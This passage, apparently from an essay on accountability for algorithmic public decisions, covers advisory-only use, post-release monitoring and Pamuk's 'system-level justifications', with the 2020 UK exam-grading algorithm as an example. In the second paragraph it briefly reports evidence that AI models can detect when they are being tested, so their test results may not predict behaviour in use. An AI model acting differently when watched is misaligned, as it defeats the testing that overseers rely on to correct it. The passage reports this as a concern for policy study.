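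Konrad and colleagues accept that for some decisions there is no plausible way to check a system's outputs. In those cases, they would bar the system from acting alone but let it advise a person who takes responsibility. That restriction helps only if the person can judge the advice, and the experiments with readers give reason to doubt that people can.

Monitoring is also easier to promise than to carry out. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States. The documents for only 62 of them (9%) included plans to study performance after release. They also cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so good test results may not predict how a system behaves in use. Average accuracy can also hide poor results for a small group of applicants.

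Testing also requires a measure of success. The city might count how many people avoid homelessness, how many children move into safe homes, or how evenly the flats go to different neighborhoods. Pamuk argues that the public should be able to contest such choices. She wants officials to give *system-level justifications*, which explain why a system pursues a goal, how its designers trained it to pursue it, and who gains or loses as a result. Citizens would judge these explanations by political standards, through hearings, legislatures and protests as well as courts.

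Her clearest example is the algorithm that assigned school-leaving grades in the United Kingdom after the pandemic canceled exams in 2020. It used each school's past results and the teachers' ranking of their students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. The algorithm followed fixed rules, had proper authorization and broke no discrimination law. The government could have given every student a valid proof that it had calculated their grade as announced.

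People objected to the pattern of results across schools and to the goal behind it. A student checking only their own grade could not have discovered that pattern. Officials explained that they had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of previous years. Their explanation let the public connect a deliberate choice with the students who lost out. Protests followed, and two senior officials left their posts.

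System-level justifications can therefore address the weights, which neither proofs nor accuracy tests can settle. But officials can rationalize too, by announcing popular goals that had little to do with how they designed the system. Pamuk acknowledges that her proposal depends on an engaged public and on effective ways to sanction officials. The proposal also does little for a household that lost its flat because the office failed to count a child. That family needs to check its own file and have the office recalculate its points.
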